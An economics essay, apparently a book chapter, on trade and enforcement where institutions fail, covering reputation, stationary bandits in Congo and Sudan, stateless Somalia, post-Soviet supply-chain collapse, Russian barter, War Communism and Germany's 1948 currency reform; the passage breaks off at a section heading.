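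Newer kinds of trade still use these institutions. Stremlau and Osman (2015) studied disputes over Zaad, the main mobile money service in Somaliland, and found that the company, police, state courts, sharia courts and elders all helped resolve them. A customer may therefore have several places to take a complaint, even though the state is weak.

### Friends at Andersonville

Where there is neither law nor much trade, friends may be the only protection people have. Costa and Kahn (2005), in *Surviving Andersonville*, report that 27% of Union soldiers captured in or after July 1863, during the Civil War, died in captivity, and that the rate at Andersonville prison may have reached 40%. Using two independent data sets, they found that men with more friends in camp were more likely to survive.

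The records don't list friendships, so Costa and Kahn used each man's military company and home town to identify his likely friends. This has an advantage over asking survivors about their friendships, because sociable or healthy men may make friends more easily, whereas which comrades ended up in the same camp depended largely on the fighting. In a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they write that ties between relatives, and between comrades of the same ethnicity, helped more than ties between other men from the same company.

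Camp size and age mattered more to prisoners' survival than the number of friends they had. *Heroes and Cowards, part II* (2008), a Marginal Revolution extract from the researchers' later book, estimates that if every prisoner had been in a camp of 7,500 men, fewer than 60% would have survived instead of more than 80%.

Costa and Kahn could not observe what friends did for each other, which may have included sharing food, nursing the sick or fighting off thieves. The study is therefore better evidence of the value of personal ties than of how people enforce a bargain. Pinker's *The Saving Reach of Social Connections* reports a newer study with a similar result for prisoners in Nazi camps.

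### Why reputation weakens with distance

Reputation works best among people who meet often and hear about each other. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, models what happens as their world grows. His traders are spread around a circle, where distance can represent geography, line of business or social ties. Each trader deals with two partners in turn, usually people close to him. Distant partners offer larger gains from honest trade, but if a trader cheats one of them, the news is less likely to reach his next partner.

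To illustrate the honesty condition with rough numbers, suppose the chance that news gets through is e^(−0.1x), where x is the distance in kilometres, and keep v = 10 and d = 0.9. A trader then does better by cheating only if it gains him more than 90 with a next-door neighbour, about 33 with someone 10 km away, or about 12 with someone 20 km away. If cheating gains him 30, he stays honest with partners up to about 11 km away and cheats those beyond.

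Dixit finds that everyone can deal honestly with everyone else only if the world is small enough. If it grows past that size, even some pairs who used to trust each other are likely to stop. A cheat's next partner is then more likely to be a distant stranger who hasn't heard about the cheating, so the cheat has less to lose. Outside enforcement is worth its expense only in a large world, and even then people may be no better off than in a small, self-governing community.

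Larger economies tend to switch to law because of cost. According to *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, the marginal cost of monitoring and communication rises as a trading community expands, until a state legal system is cheaper even with the cost of setting it up. Communities can delay the switch by organising how they share news. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* analyses an arrangement in which a monitor in each small market detects cheating there and tells the monitors of the other markets, so traders need to follow only their own monitor's reports.

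Recent trade data fit the idea that being near a trading partner can substitute for courts. Espinoza and Morales-Arilla (2026) examined exports of individual products between pairs of countries and found that the quality of contract enforcement mattered mainly for specialised goods traded over long distances. A buyer of custom-made parts can visit a nearby supplier to check on the work, but frequent visits to another continent cost too much. Business travel and passenger flights also fell more steeply with distance when the destination had weak contract enforcement.

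If courts fail in a large economy, trade between distant firms that know little about each other is most at risk. Local shops may still give credit while a factory has to pay in advance for a machine from abroad. Masten and Prufer (2014) argue that courts weaken the community enforcement that people would otherwise use. A country that has depended on good courts for generations may therefore have few trading communities ready to enforce agreements instead.

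### Who gets shut out

An honest newcomer can still fail to get credit, because the seller doesn't know whether anyone would hear about a default. Suppose a local shopkeeper and a newcomer each want stock worth 60, and both have d = 0.9 and v = 10. The wholesaler can safely let the local owe the whole amount, since his limit is 90. If p is only 0.3 for the newcomer, he can have 27 on credit and must pay the other 33 in cash. Irish publicans followed much the same logic when they cashed their regulars' cheques and refused strangers'.

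A seller may instead charge strangers more. If he expects one in ten never to pay, he has to add about 11% to the price to break even. But the higher price makes the debt larger, which gives the buyer more reason to default, and honest buyers may go elsewhere if they can. Beyond some point, refusing credit is safer for the seller.

Trusting every newcomer from the start can weaken the threat of exclusion for everyone. A trader who would lose 90 in future profits if his group excluded him has good reason to be honest. But if he could join another group, and starting again would cost him only 20, he would cheat whenever it gained him more than 20. Groups therefore have a reason to make newcomers begin with small orders, pay a deposit or find a member who will vouch for them. Honest newcomers must meet these requirements too, because nobody can yet tell them from cheats.

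Refugees are especially poorly placed to buy on credit. They have left behind the people who knew them, may have no cash for a deposit, and are likely to move again, so sellers have reason to assume that both p and d are low. A relative or an established trader can help by guaranteeing their debts, but only if sellers already trust the guarantor. Those without a guarantor may have to pay cash for everything, however reliable they were at home.

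## Armed groups, protection and taxation where the state has failed

A wholesaler whose customers always pay can still lose his rice to gunmen at a roadblock. The threat of being shut out of future trade restrains people who want to trade again, but it doesn't deter gunmen who don't need the traders' business. Where there are no longer any police, traders usually have to buy protection from whoever has weapons.

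Suppose a trader sends goods worth $1,000 along a road where bandits rob three trucks in ten. An escort that prevented every robbery would be worth up to $300 to him. But men who can fight off bandits can also rob trucks, and if they raise the risk to six in ten for anyone travelling without them, they can charge up to $600 for the same escort. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1985 that governments began in much the same business as racketeers, and differ from them mainly in tending to monopolise violence.

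### Roving and stationary bandits

In China in the 1920s, many people preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily every year to bandits who robbed them once and left. Olson (1993) set out to explain why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything he can, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, so he can collect again next year if people still have a reason to produce.

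Suppose a village would grow 100 sacks of grain if nobody took any, and grows one sack fewer for each percentage point of the crop it expects to lose. At a tax rate t it grows 100(1 − t) sacks, and the ruler collects 100t(1 − t).

| Who takes the grain | Rate | Sacks grown | Sacks taken | Sacks kept by villagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandits | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stationary bandit | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
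| A militia whose members earn a third of what villagers keep | 25% | 75 | about 19 | about 56 |

The stationary bandit stops raising his tax at 50% because a higher rate would shrink the crop so much that he would collect less. The militia stops at a lower rate because its tax also reduces its members' own earnings. Olson uses the same reasoning to argue that a democratic majority would tax less than an autocrat.

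A stationary bandit also has some reason to repair a bridge or keep order. If he takes half of all output, he will spend a sack of grain on the bridge only if the repair adds at least two sacks to the harvest, whereas the villagers would want the repair if it added more than one.

All this depends on the commander expecting to stay. When the 50 sacks are in the barn, he can take 25 now and 25 every year after, or seize all 50 and get nothing later. If d is again the weight he gives the next year, taking 25 a year is worth 25 / (1 − d) sacks, which is at least 50 only if d is at least 0.5. If the villagers also own cattle worth 50 sacks that he could seize, d must be at least 0.75. A commander who expects a rival to drive him out before the next harvest will therefore loot the village. Olson adds that a ruler with such a short horizon will repudiate his debts and print money.

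Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not necessarily try to maximise profit. The objection is fair, and the theory probably works better for a local commander who lives on what he collects than for a dictator with an ideology.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

The Congolese government lost control of much of the country's east in the 1990s, and armed groups have taxed miners and villagers there ever since. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, used two jumps in mineral prices to study when such groups settle in one place. His surveyors reconstructed what armed groups had done in 239 villages and 411 mines each year from 1995 to 2013. Because they relied on people's memories, they spent a week in each village and checked private household interviews against the accounts of elders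 and people in the mining trade.

Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner produces around 20 kg a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kg, so a guard on the path can easily see it and take a share. A gold miner produces at most ten grams a day and can hide it, sometimes by swallowing it.

In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, and a rush by buyers pushed the mineral's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors sought safe investments. Events in a single Congolese village could hardly affect either world price, so Sánchez de la Sierra could compare how places with coltan and places with gold changed as prices moved.

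The coltan boom first brought violence. The share of coltan areas that armed groups attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold areas. The groups then settled at the coltan mines, took a share of the ore as it left and guarded the miners. They did this mainly near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out.

When the gold price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. Because they couldn't find the gold to tax it, they sold permits to work in the mines and taxed the village food markets. This required more organisation, and groups became more likely to run a tax administration as the gold price rose. The coltan boom instead led groups to dismantle their administrations in villages near coltan mines, presumably because roadblocks at the mines were an easier source of money.

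Some of these groups came to resemble small states. In 2017 the NDC-R militia controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It counted the population, collected a monthly poll tax and punished theft. It also charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's.

Whether villagers gained depended on who was in charge. The study measures welfare by cattle purchases, the number of people moving in, and weddings, which require an expensive bride price. On a combined index, villages were 0.24 standard deviations better off with a militia in control than with no armed group, and 0.32 better off with Congolese soldiers in control, who taxed villagers illegally. Outside groups, such as the rebel movement M23, brought no gain.

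Groups may have chosen villages that were about to prosper anyway, so Sánchez de la Sierra also used a 2003 peace agreement that led several groups to withdraw at about the same time. He found an even larger benefit from militias. This estimate assumes that, apart from removing the groups, the agreement affected these villages in the same way as others.

His explanation is that militias care more about the people they tax, but one of his results does not fit it well. Village militias, whose members nearly all shared the chief's ethnicity, had no statistically significant effect. The benefit came from larger regional militias, which households had considered legitimate in only 20% of cases. He suggests that village militias were too weak to protect people, so strength may have mattered at least as much as goodwill.

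In a follow-up study, *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues tested what happens when bandits lose their future income. By 2009 armed groups were taxing and protecting various remote villages, until an international military operation stopped them from collecting taxes. The study found that the same groups then violently robbed those villages, as Olson's theory predicts. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues treat this as a harm the state has to consider before it acts against rebels. An army that stops a militia from taxing a village without staying to guard it may leave the villagers worse off.

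### Roadblocks in Sudan

Several authorities tax the same goods in Darfur, the western region of Sudan that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) largely control. The Sudan Transparency and Policy Tracker, a think tank, described the system in May 2026. Local administrations that the RSF set up tax markets, goods in transit and border crossings, and use the money to pay teachers, police and their own staff. RSF units and allied militias also run roadblocks, where they charge traders, passengers and aid convoys. The fighters and their field commanders keep most of the roadblock money.

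Paying armed groups does not reliably keep traders safe. ACAPS (2025), an organisation that analyses humanitarian crises, reports that armed groups in West and Central Darfur, including the RSF, charge checkpoint fees but also loot markets and attack traders. The fees raise prices, so households can afford less food.

Several toll collectors on one road do more damage than a single one would, even if they all plan to stay, because each ignores the revenue the others lose when his toll reduces traffic. Suppose 100 trucks a week would use a road without tolls, and each percentage point of profit taken in tolls keeps one truck away. A single group would collect the most by charging 50%. Fifty trucks would travel, and the group would collect the equivalent of 25 trucks' profits. Four commanders each maximizing their own revenue would charge 20% apiece, or 80% in total. Only 20 trucks would travel,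 and the commanders would collect the equivalent of 16 trucks' profits altogether.

The commanders could earn more by agreeing on one toll, but they would have to trust somebody to share out the money. The RSF's parallel government, known as Tasis, has had a similar problem. Its ministers tried to take over the revenue that local administrations collect, and the administrations resisted. Tasis appears to have no central budget, which has slowed its attempts to provide public services.

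The army-led government is also short of money. Africa Intelligence's *Khartoum government increases provincial tax burden to fund war* (2026) reports that the government's 2027 finance bill shifts more of the cost of the war onto the provinces as state revenue declines. According to the Sudan Transparency and Policy Tracker, petty extraction has become normal in army-held areas, even within the security and justice institutions.

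### Rival money and the Future Bank

After the RSF banned the army-led government's new banknotes, people in its territory kept using the old ones. RSF fighters also forced traders to accept unfinished notes with no signatures or serial numbers. Soldiers had allegedly looted some of these from the government's printing house.

Usable cash became so scarce that traders charged commissions of up to 40% to cash out balances in Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's payment app. In April 2026 RSF military intelligence in the city of Al Daein capped the commission at 15%, and many traders stopped offering the service.

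On 21 May 2026 Tasis appointed its own central bank governor, Hussein Yahya Jangol, who had headed the national central bank when the war began. Civil servants and fighters soon received their pay in unused notes with his signature and the date May 2022. Abdelaziz and Eltahir (2026), in *New Sudanese notes circulate in RSF areas, deepening de facto split*, could not establish where the notes came from, but a banker in Nyala, the Tasis capital, told them that they were newly printed. By late June a dollar cost more than 5,000 pounds, up from less than 600 before the war. In Xinhua's *Parallel monetary institutions risk splitting Sudan's economy, observers warn* (2026), one trader said that many merchants now preferred foreign currency for large deals.

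The Future Bank opened in Nyala in January 2026. Customers can deposit and withdraw Sudanese pounds and transfer them through an associated phone app, and some public employees received their May salaries through it. As of May it worked only as a transfer service and could not convert dollars.

The bank met a need because most ordinary banks in Darfur had closed and both sides had made Bankak risky to use. Some customers in RSF territory said their Bankak money had disappeared, or had been frozen after questionable legal complaints or on suspicion that it was financing the RSF. The RSF jailed several state employees, claiming they had received government salaries through the app. The New Arab's *How a banking app in Darfur spotlights Sudan's 'dual economy'* (2026) reports that some traders called the new service a "practical solution" after transfer restrictions had cost them business.

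The Future Bank's customers have little protection, however. Sudan's central bank has not licensed the service and warns that nobody guarantees the money in it. The Future Bank's managers have not named its shareholders. The small software company that published the app had previously made apps for a pharmacy and a grocery store. In a paper summarised by Radio Dabanga's *Sudan Transparency and Policy Tracker* (2026), the researcher Omer Sidiahmed considers the Future Bank an unlicensed money-transfer platform rather than a bank. He nevertheless argues for reducing its risks and offering people alternatives during the war, instead of waiting for peace.

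The Sudan Transparency and Policy Tracker concludes that the main beneficiaries are RSF commanders and their business partners. Its sources say the shareholders include prominent Darfur businessmen and an official in the RSF's financial wing helped design the scheme. The bank could also give Tasis some of the central control it lacks. If salaries and taxes went through one set of accounts, whoever ran them could see who was paying whom and freeze an opponent's money. That would strengthen the RSF's leaders and perhaps weaken commanders who live on cash from roadblocks, but it would not by itself make those commanders remove the roadblocks.

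### Were Somalis better off without a state?

If a state can be the worst bandit in a country, people might gain from its collapse. In *Better off stateless*, Leeson (2007) argues that this happened in Somalia. He compares 18 development indicators from 1985–1990, the last years of Siad Barre's government, with figures mostly from 2000–2005. Fourteen improved, access to water stayed the same, and adult literacy and school enrolment got worse. Measured income per person fell, but Leeson counts this indicator as uncertain because he thinks the earlier figure was inflated.

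| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Income per person (adjusted for prices) | $836 | $600 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |

Somalia had no statistical office, and some of the figures are hard to believe. The share of babies born underweight supposedly fell from 16% to 0.3%, far below the rate in any rich country.

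Trade seems to have recovered. Annual cattle sales at Garissa, a Kenyan market near the border, rose from under 25,000 in 1989 to more than 100,000 in 1998. Brokers there guaranteed that no animal was stolen and were liable if one was. Their fees did not rise between 1988 and 1998, which suggests that theft had not become more common. Militias charged traders too, but Leeson cites an estimate that payments to a local strongman seldom exceeded 5%, with about another 5% for security. Together, these charges are much lower than the 50% that would suit the stationary bandit in the village example.

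None of the indicators in Leeson's comparison covers the year after the government fell, when war and drought killed about 300,000 people, according to an estimate he quotes. Somalis who survived to 2005 may have been better off than in 1990, but that doesn't mean the collapse did more good than harm.

Barre's state is also a very low standard for comparison. It had nationalised land, killed civilians and repeatedly devalued people's savings. By the end of the 1980s, the military and administration took 90% of its recurrent spending. Civil war broke out in the north in 1988, so the "before" figures partly describe a state that was already collapsing.

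Money from abroad also complicates the comparison. Foreign aid fell from 58% of national income in the mid-1980s to 9%, which makes the later improvements more impressive. It also helps explain the drop in schooling, because aid had paid for nearly all schooling. But Somalis abroad were sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. For a population of roughly eight million, that is $60 to $125 per person, in a country where average income at market exchange rates was $226. Leeson replies that Barre had outlawed an earlier remittance system, so the collapse made these transfers easier. He has a point, but many senders had fled the war and were earning their money in countries with working states.

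He also compares Somalia with its neighbours to check whether it would have improved anyway. Somalia did better than Kenya and Djibouti on life expectancy, which fell by about 15% in both. But AIDS was a major cause of the fall in Kenya, so that fall is weak evidence about the effect of having a government.

Ethiopia is a more useful comparison because it also got rid of a brutal military regime in 1991 but replaced it with another government. Its life expectancy rose by 9%, against Somalia's 5.4%, and its infant mortality fell by 28.5%, against 24.4%. Access to sanitation also improved much more in Ethiopia, though access to clean water declined slightly there. Replacing a predatory government therefore seems to have done at least as much good as having no government. *Somalia after state collapse*, by Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, finds that Somalia's economic performance improved relative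 to other African countries while it was stateless, but that comparison also uses Barre's rule as its baseline.

Somalia's national figures also include Somaliland and Puntland, which had weak governments of their own. About 45% of people in Somaliland had access to water, compared with 29% in Somalia as a whole, although its maternal death rate was higher.

The evidence suggests that Somalis probably gained from losing Barre's government, and that private protection was good enough for some trades to grow. This is a narrower claim than the title of Leeson's article, "Better Off Stateless". Leeson accepts that a limited government might serve Somalia better than none, but he doubts that Somalia would get one. The three most serious renewals of conflict came during the strongest efforts to restore a central government, because each faction feared what a rival would do with it.

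## How supply chains break, and how production recovers

When the Soviet Union broke up, most of its factories and workers were still there, yet output collapsed. By 1996 official output was less than half its 1989 level in ten of the fifteen new countries. Some production had moved where statisticians couldn't see it, but even allowing for this, output fell by an estimated 35% between 1989 and 1994. Standard theory suggested that ending Soviet planning should have raised output, because the planning was so wasteful.

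In *Disorganization*, Blanchard and Kremer (1997) trace part of the collapse to the breakdown of links between firms. A Soviet factory often knew of only one supplier for a part, and the planners could force that supplier to deliver. Once the planners lost this power, the factory had to persuade each supplier separately to deliver.

### One missing part

Suppose a tractor factory needs n parts, each from a different supplier. If it gets them all, it produces goods worth 1 per part, and if any is missing, it produces nothing. Each supplier has an outside offer, perhaps from a foreign buyer, and only the supplier knows how good it is. The offers are spread evenly between 0 and c. The factory names a single price p, which each supplier can take or leave.

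A supplier accepts with probability p/c, so all n accept with probability (p/c)ⁿ, and the factory then earns n(1 − p). Its expected profit is highest at

p = n / (n + 1),

or at c if that is lower, since no supplier has an offer above c. A factory with one supplier therefore offers 0.5. A factory with four offers up to 0.8, because more people could refuse.

| | c = 0.8 | c = 1 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
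| Chance that production goes ahead, one supplier | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Chance that production goes ahead, four suppliers | 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Total output per part, one supplier | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Total output per part, four suppliers | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

When c is 0.8, the factory with four suppliers matches the best offer any of them could get elsewhere, so it never stops. When c rises to 1.2, it still offers 0.8, because the extra reliability isn't worth a higher price. Each supplier now accepts two times in three, and all four accept only one time in five. The factory with one supplier was less reliable to begin with but loses much less.

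Total output includes what suppliers produce elsewhere when the factory stops. Better outside offers raise it slightly when the factory has one supplier, but lower it by more than a quarter when there are four, even though every supplier has better options. When c is 1, no outside offer is worth more than the part is worth to the factory, so stopping production is always wasteful. Production stops anyway because the factory can't tell which suppliers are bluffing. Total output doesn't return to its old level until c reaches about 2.

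Production can also fail if the suppliers set the prices. In Blanchard and Kremer's version of this case, only the factory knows what its product will be worth, and the suppliers have no outside offers. With n suppliers, production goes ahead with probability 1/(n + 1), or one time in five when there are four. Each supplier ignores the business that the others lose because of its high price, as the commanders of rival roadblocks do when they set their tolls.

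Production that passes through several factories is also vulnerable where courts don't enforce contracts. A half-finished gearbox may be worthless to everyone except the next factory in line. That factory can wait until the gearbox exists and then pay only half of what it expects to receive. Every earlier factory faces the same problem, so the payment halves at each step back towards the raw material. After four halvings, a supplier whose metal would end up in a $100 product expects only $6.25, so it will sell the metal elsewhere for $7. An enforceable contract signed before production began would prevent this.

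Workers' expectations about each other can do as much damage as outside offers. In the paper's third model, a firm produces 1 per worker if all its key workers stay and 0.2 if it has to replace any of them. Workers must decide whether to stay before they know what the others will do. Suppose their outside offers range up to 1.01, so that only one worker in a hundred has an offer better than staying when everyone else stays. Expected output per worker is 0.92 with two key workers but only 0.21 with three, because most of the three-worker firm's key workers leave for fear that somebody else will. If they could see each other's decisions first, output with three workers would be above 0.97.

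A firm with plenty of cash could solve this problem by promising each worker full pay whether or not the others stayed. If everyone believed the promise and stayed, the firm would never have to pay out more than it earned. Few post-Soviet firms had enough money or credit to make such a promise believable. Suppliers had the same worry as workers when a factory could pay them only after selling its product.

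### Which Soviet goods fell most

If this theory is right, output should have fallen most for goods with complicated supply chains. Blanchard and Kremer tested this on 159 goods in seven former Soviet republics, Albania and Macedonia, mostly from 1992 to 1994. They measured an industry's complexity by squaring each input's share of the industry's purchases and subtracting the sum of the squares from 1. An industry that buys one input scores 0, and one that spends equally on ten scores 0.9. Cotton products scored 0.19, bread 0.34 and medical equipment 0.94.

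Output fell by 46% on average. Each additional standard deviation of complexity (0.16 on the index) went with a further fall of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. The effect is near the bottom of that range after allowing for durable goods, which people stop buying in any recession. On this measure, complexity accounts for only a modest part of the collapse. But the measure is crude, since it counts inputs rather than hard-to-replace suppliers and rates logging as more complex than railway equipment. Such errors tend to hide a real effect, although the index may also pick up some of the effect of durability.

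Surveys of firms give more direct evidence. In 1991, 82% of Russian industrial firms said a shortage of materials was limiting production. The government freed most prices in January 1992, and the share fell to 46% that year and 23% the next, but it was still 22% in 1995. By early 1996, the share was only 5% in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

Materials shortages were much worse in Kyrgyzstan than in Russia. In 1993, a year after Kyrgyzstan freed prices, 57% of its food processors and 63% of its wood and paper firms named materials as their main problem. New borders don't seem to explain this, because industries that bought more of their materials abroad reported no more shortages than the rest. High inflation may explain some of it.

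Russian firms lost 18% of their working hours to complete stoppages in 1994. They attributed 53% of that lost time to a lack of demand and 35% to a lack of materials.

### Barter and unpaid bills in Russia

Russian firms also ran short of money. In 1991, 18% said a lack of finance was limiting production, and by 1994, 64% did. Many kept supplying each other anyway. In *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?*, Recanatini and Ryterman (2000) accept Blanchard and Kremer's argument but consider it incomplete, and look at how new economic institutions develop when the old ones fail.

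The simplest way to do without cash was to cancel debts against one another, as merchants had at medieval fairs. Suppose a coal mine owes a railway 100 for freight, the railway owes a power station 100 for electricity, and the power station owes the mine 60 for coal. They can cancel 60 from each debt but must find another way to settle the rest.

Where debts don't form a circle, somebody has to accept goods as payment. A steel mill might pay for its gas in steel, which the gas company trades to a pipe factory for pipes. If the gas company already has enough pipes, it has to find a builder who wants some and can offer something useful in return. Each extra trade takes time, and the goods may arrive late or be of poor quality.

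Barter grew from 5% of Russian industrial sales in 1992 to nearly 55% in 1998 (*Barter in Russia*). The federal government received 40% of its 1997 taxes in forms other than money (Gaddy and Ickes 1998, *A Simple Four-Sector Model of Russia's "Virtual" Economy*). A commission that President Yeltsin appointed to investigate poor tax collection found that the largest companies did 73% of their business without money (Brookings, *Russia's Virtual Economy*). In 1996 and 1997 the gas and electricity monopolies reported cash receipts as low as 15–20% of revenue. Instead of cash, they took promissory notes, coal, metal, machinery and even jet fighters, among other things (*Barter for Price Discrimination?*). Wages also went unpaid, and some workers received their factory's products (Aris 2026, *Is Russia's virtual economy reappearing?*).

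Economists disagreed about whether barter helped. Some thought it kept sound firms open when they could not get cash or credit, in which case the government could revive ordinary trade by supplying more money. Gaddy and Ickes thought it mainly hid losses. Suppose a factory makes a machine that nobody would buy for more than 60, and the gas company accepts it as full payment for gas worth 100. The factory appears to have paid its bill, but the gas company has given it 40. *A Model of Russia's "Virtual Economy"* shows how such transfers from productive to loss-making industries can suit everyone involved and still discourage firms from changing. In that case, more money would do little good, because the factory would still be making machines worth less than they cost.

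Other explanations put more emphasis on trust. Marin and Schnitzer, in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, studied 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997. They argue that goods can serve as collateral when collecting a debt would cost too much. A supplier who wouldn't trust a customer to pay in three months may still deliver in return for some of the customer's goods. On this account, barter partly repairs the broken links that Blanchard and Kremer describe. *The Vanishing Barter Economy in Russia*, a reply to Ickes, also concludes that a lack of trust explains the data better than hidden losses do.

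The reasons for barter may also have changed over time. In a large sample of Russian firms, Komarov (2004) found that firms began paying without money because they were short of it, and continued partly because the tax authorities could take unpaid taxes directly from their bank accounts. A firm with tax debts was therefore better off being paid in goods such as coal, and extra money alone would not have persuaded it to go back to using a bank.

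Barter fell sharply after Russia's financial crisis of August 1998, and firms paid more of their taxes in cash. This is evidence against the idea that most firms needed barter to survive. But Brookings' *The Virtual Economy and Economic Recovery in Russia* argues that these changes don't prove real reform. A gas company can support a failing factory just as well by selling it cheap gas for cash.

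### Hirshleifer's survey of disasters

In the early 1960s the US Air Force wanted to know what might happen to an economy after a nuclear war. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied earlier catastrophes and published *Disaster and Recovery* in 1963. He was fairly optimistic. *Economic Recovery* (Hirshleifer, 1965) expects a period of hardship after a nuclear attack but finds no reason in history to despair of eventual recovery.

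His article for Econlib, an online economics library, separates disasters that strike one community from those that threaten a whole society. The fire-bombing of Hamburg in summer 1943 destroyed about half the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of those at risk. Yet electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80% of its productivity. The rest of Germany could send supplies and take in evacuees, and its money and railways still worked.

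A whole society has no similar place to turn for help. Its collapse can also begin without much physical damage. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021) reprints a passage from the survey that attributes collapses in which "no obvious destruction of resources may be visible" to threats to property and disruption of monetary exchange.

Trade between town and country usually breaks first. In the sequence Hirshleifer describes, war makes food scarce and the government caps its price to keep the cities calm. Farmers then send less food to the cities. City people turn to black markets, barter and trips to the countryside, which takes time away from work. Some leave for good, so factories produce less for farmers to buy, and farmers have even less reason to sell. If the government then seizes the crop, farmers may stop growing more than they eat.

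### Russia under War Communism

Russia went through nearly the whole sequence between 1914 and 1921. Before the First World War it exported about 10 million tons of grain a year, and officials expected this grain to feed the army and cities once exports stopped. Much of the grain never reached the market, because factories had switched to military production and peasants found little to buy with the money they earned.

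The Bolsheviks took power in late 1917 and soon used force. They banned private trade in grain and requisitioned whatever they thought peasants didn't need for food and seed. This was effectively a 100% tax on any extra grain, though peasants would have had little reason to grow more even without it, because there was still hardly anything to buy. The government also took over the banks and large factories in 1918, and by the end of 1920 had extended state ownership to workshops with one or two workers. This system later became known as War Communism. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, estimate how far output fell:

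| Output as a percentage of 1913 | 1917 | 1918 | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 16 | 22 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 44 | 49 | 54 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 50 | 45 | 54 |
| Transport | 79 | 21 | 17 | 21 | 27 |
| National income per person | 77 | 47 | 41 | 37 | 43 |

Small workshops held up much better than large factories, as Blanchard and Kremer's theory would predict, because a cobbler needs fewer suppliers than a locomotive factory. But the state also took over large factories first, so the table cannot show how much each cause contributed.

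Many city people survived through illegal trade. "Bagmen" travelled to areas with surplus grain and carried it back in sacks. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Bagmen* reproduces newspaper reports from early 1918. Some bagmen were peasants trying to feed their families, and one told a congress in Omsk that he had travelled over 2,000 km. Others were professional dealers who knew where guards searched the trains, and some were passengers taking home a sack of flour. At Grafskii station, guards fired a machine gun at the carriage roofs before throwing the sacks out. Experienced bagmen tried to pass at night and charged high prices because of the risks.

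Many bagmen worked in partnerships or cooperatives, according to *The Third Front in the Russian Civil War*. *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (Fraser Institute, 2023), citing Hirshleifer's survey, reports that town dwellers got well over half their food through illegal channels. This trade saved many lives, but the populations of Moscow and Petrograd still fell by more than half between 1917 and 1920. In the spring of 1919, an average worker in Petrograd ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day.

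Harrison and Markevich doubt that the civil war was the main cause of the collapse, because output fell fastest in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants sowed a fifth less land in provinces with fighting, but also 12% less in provinces without any. This suggests that confiscation did much of the harm, although conscription and the loss of trade could also have affected the peaceful provinces.

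According to newer figures, large-scale industry had already lost most of its output by 1919, and output then stayed roughly level. These figures do not support Hirshleifer's timing, which put the worst of the collapse after the Bolsheviks' military victory, when they moved against the remaining private businesses. His broader point still holds, since the economy failed to revive when the fighting stopped.

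Peasant revolts and a naval mutiny forced the Soviet government to change its economic policy in March 1921. *Russia's Last Capitalists* (Ball, 1990) describes how the government legalised much of the private business it had banned. Under this New Economic Policy, a tax in kind took a share of each farm's output, and peasants could sell the rest.

According to the Fraser Institute, industrial output in 1923 was 75% higher than in 1920, and farm output was 17% higher. But industry had produced only about 20% of its 1913 output in 1920, so the increase brought it to about 36%. Recovery came too late for many people. Drought struck in 1921 after several poor harvests, and more than five million people may have died of hunger and disease. Harrison and Markevich date the recovery from 1922 and find that average incomes were still below their prewar level in 1929.

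### Germany from 1945 to 1948

Germany's occupiers kept the Nazi price controls, which began with a freeze in 1936. Since then, the money supply had grown more than tenfold. In 1923, excess money had pushed prices up until the mark was worthless. This time prices could not legally rise, so the Reichsmark kept its official value but bought little beyond the ration. In the American zone, the official daily ration was about 950 calories in July 1945, 1,550 in late 1946 and 1,040 the next spring, and the authorities did not always supply the full ration.

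Germans traded outside the official system, much as the prisoners had when their camp fixed prices. At weekends, city people crowded into slow trains or onto their roofs and travelled, sometimes hundreds of miles, to swap clothes and furniture for enough potatoes or grain to last a week or two. Firms also bartered, and held back finished goods rather than sell them for money they couldn't use.

Damaged transport links, as well as price controls, held back production. According to *Origins of the Social Market Economy and the Currency Reform of 1948*, only one permanent bridge across the Rhine was still standing in May 1945. The history podcaster Rank puts industrial output in 1947 at a third of its 1938 level and food production at 51%.

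On 20 June 1948 the western occupiers replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark and cut the money supply by 93%. Someone with 1,000 Reichsmarks in the bank ended up with about 65 Deutsche Marks, while a shopkeeper kept all their stock. Ludwig Erhard, who directed economic policy in the American and British zones, lifted many price controls over the next few months. The military government also cut taxes. The marginal rate on a median income was 18% in 1950, compared with 85% on an equivalent income in 1948.

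Shops filled the next day. Short-distance rail passenger traffic immediately fell to less than 40% of its earlier volume, because people no longer had to look for food on weekends. In the American and British zones, the official index of industrial production (1936 = 100) rose from 51 in June to 78 in December.

### How much did the reform achieve?

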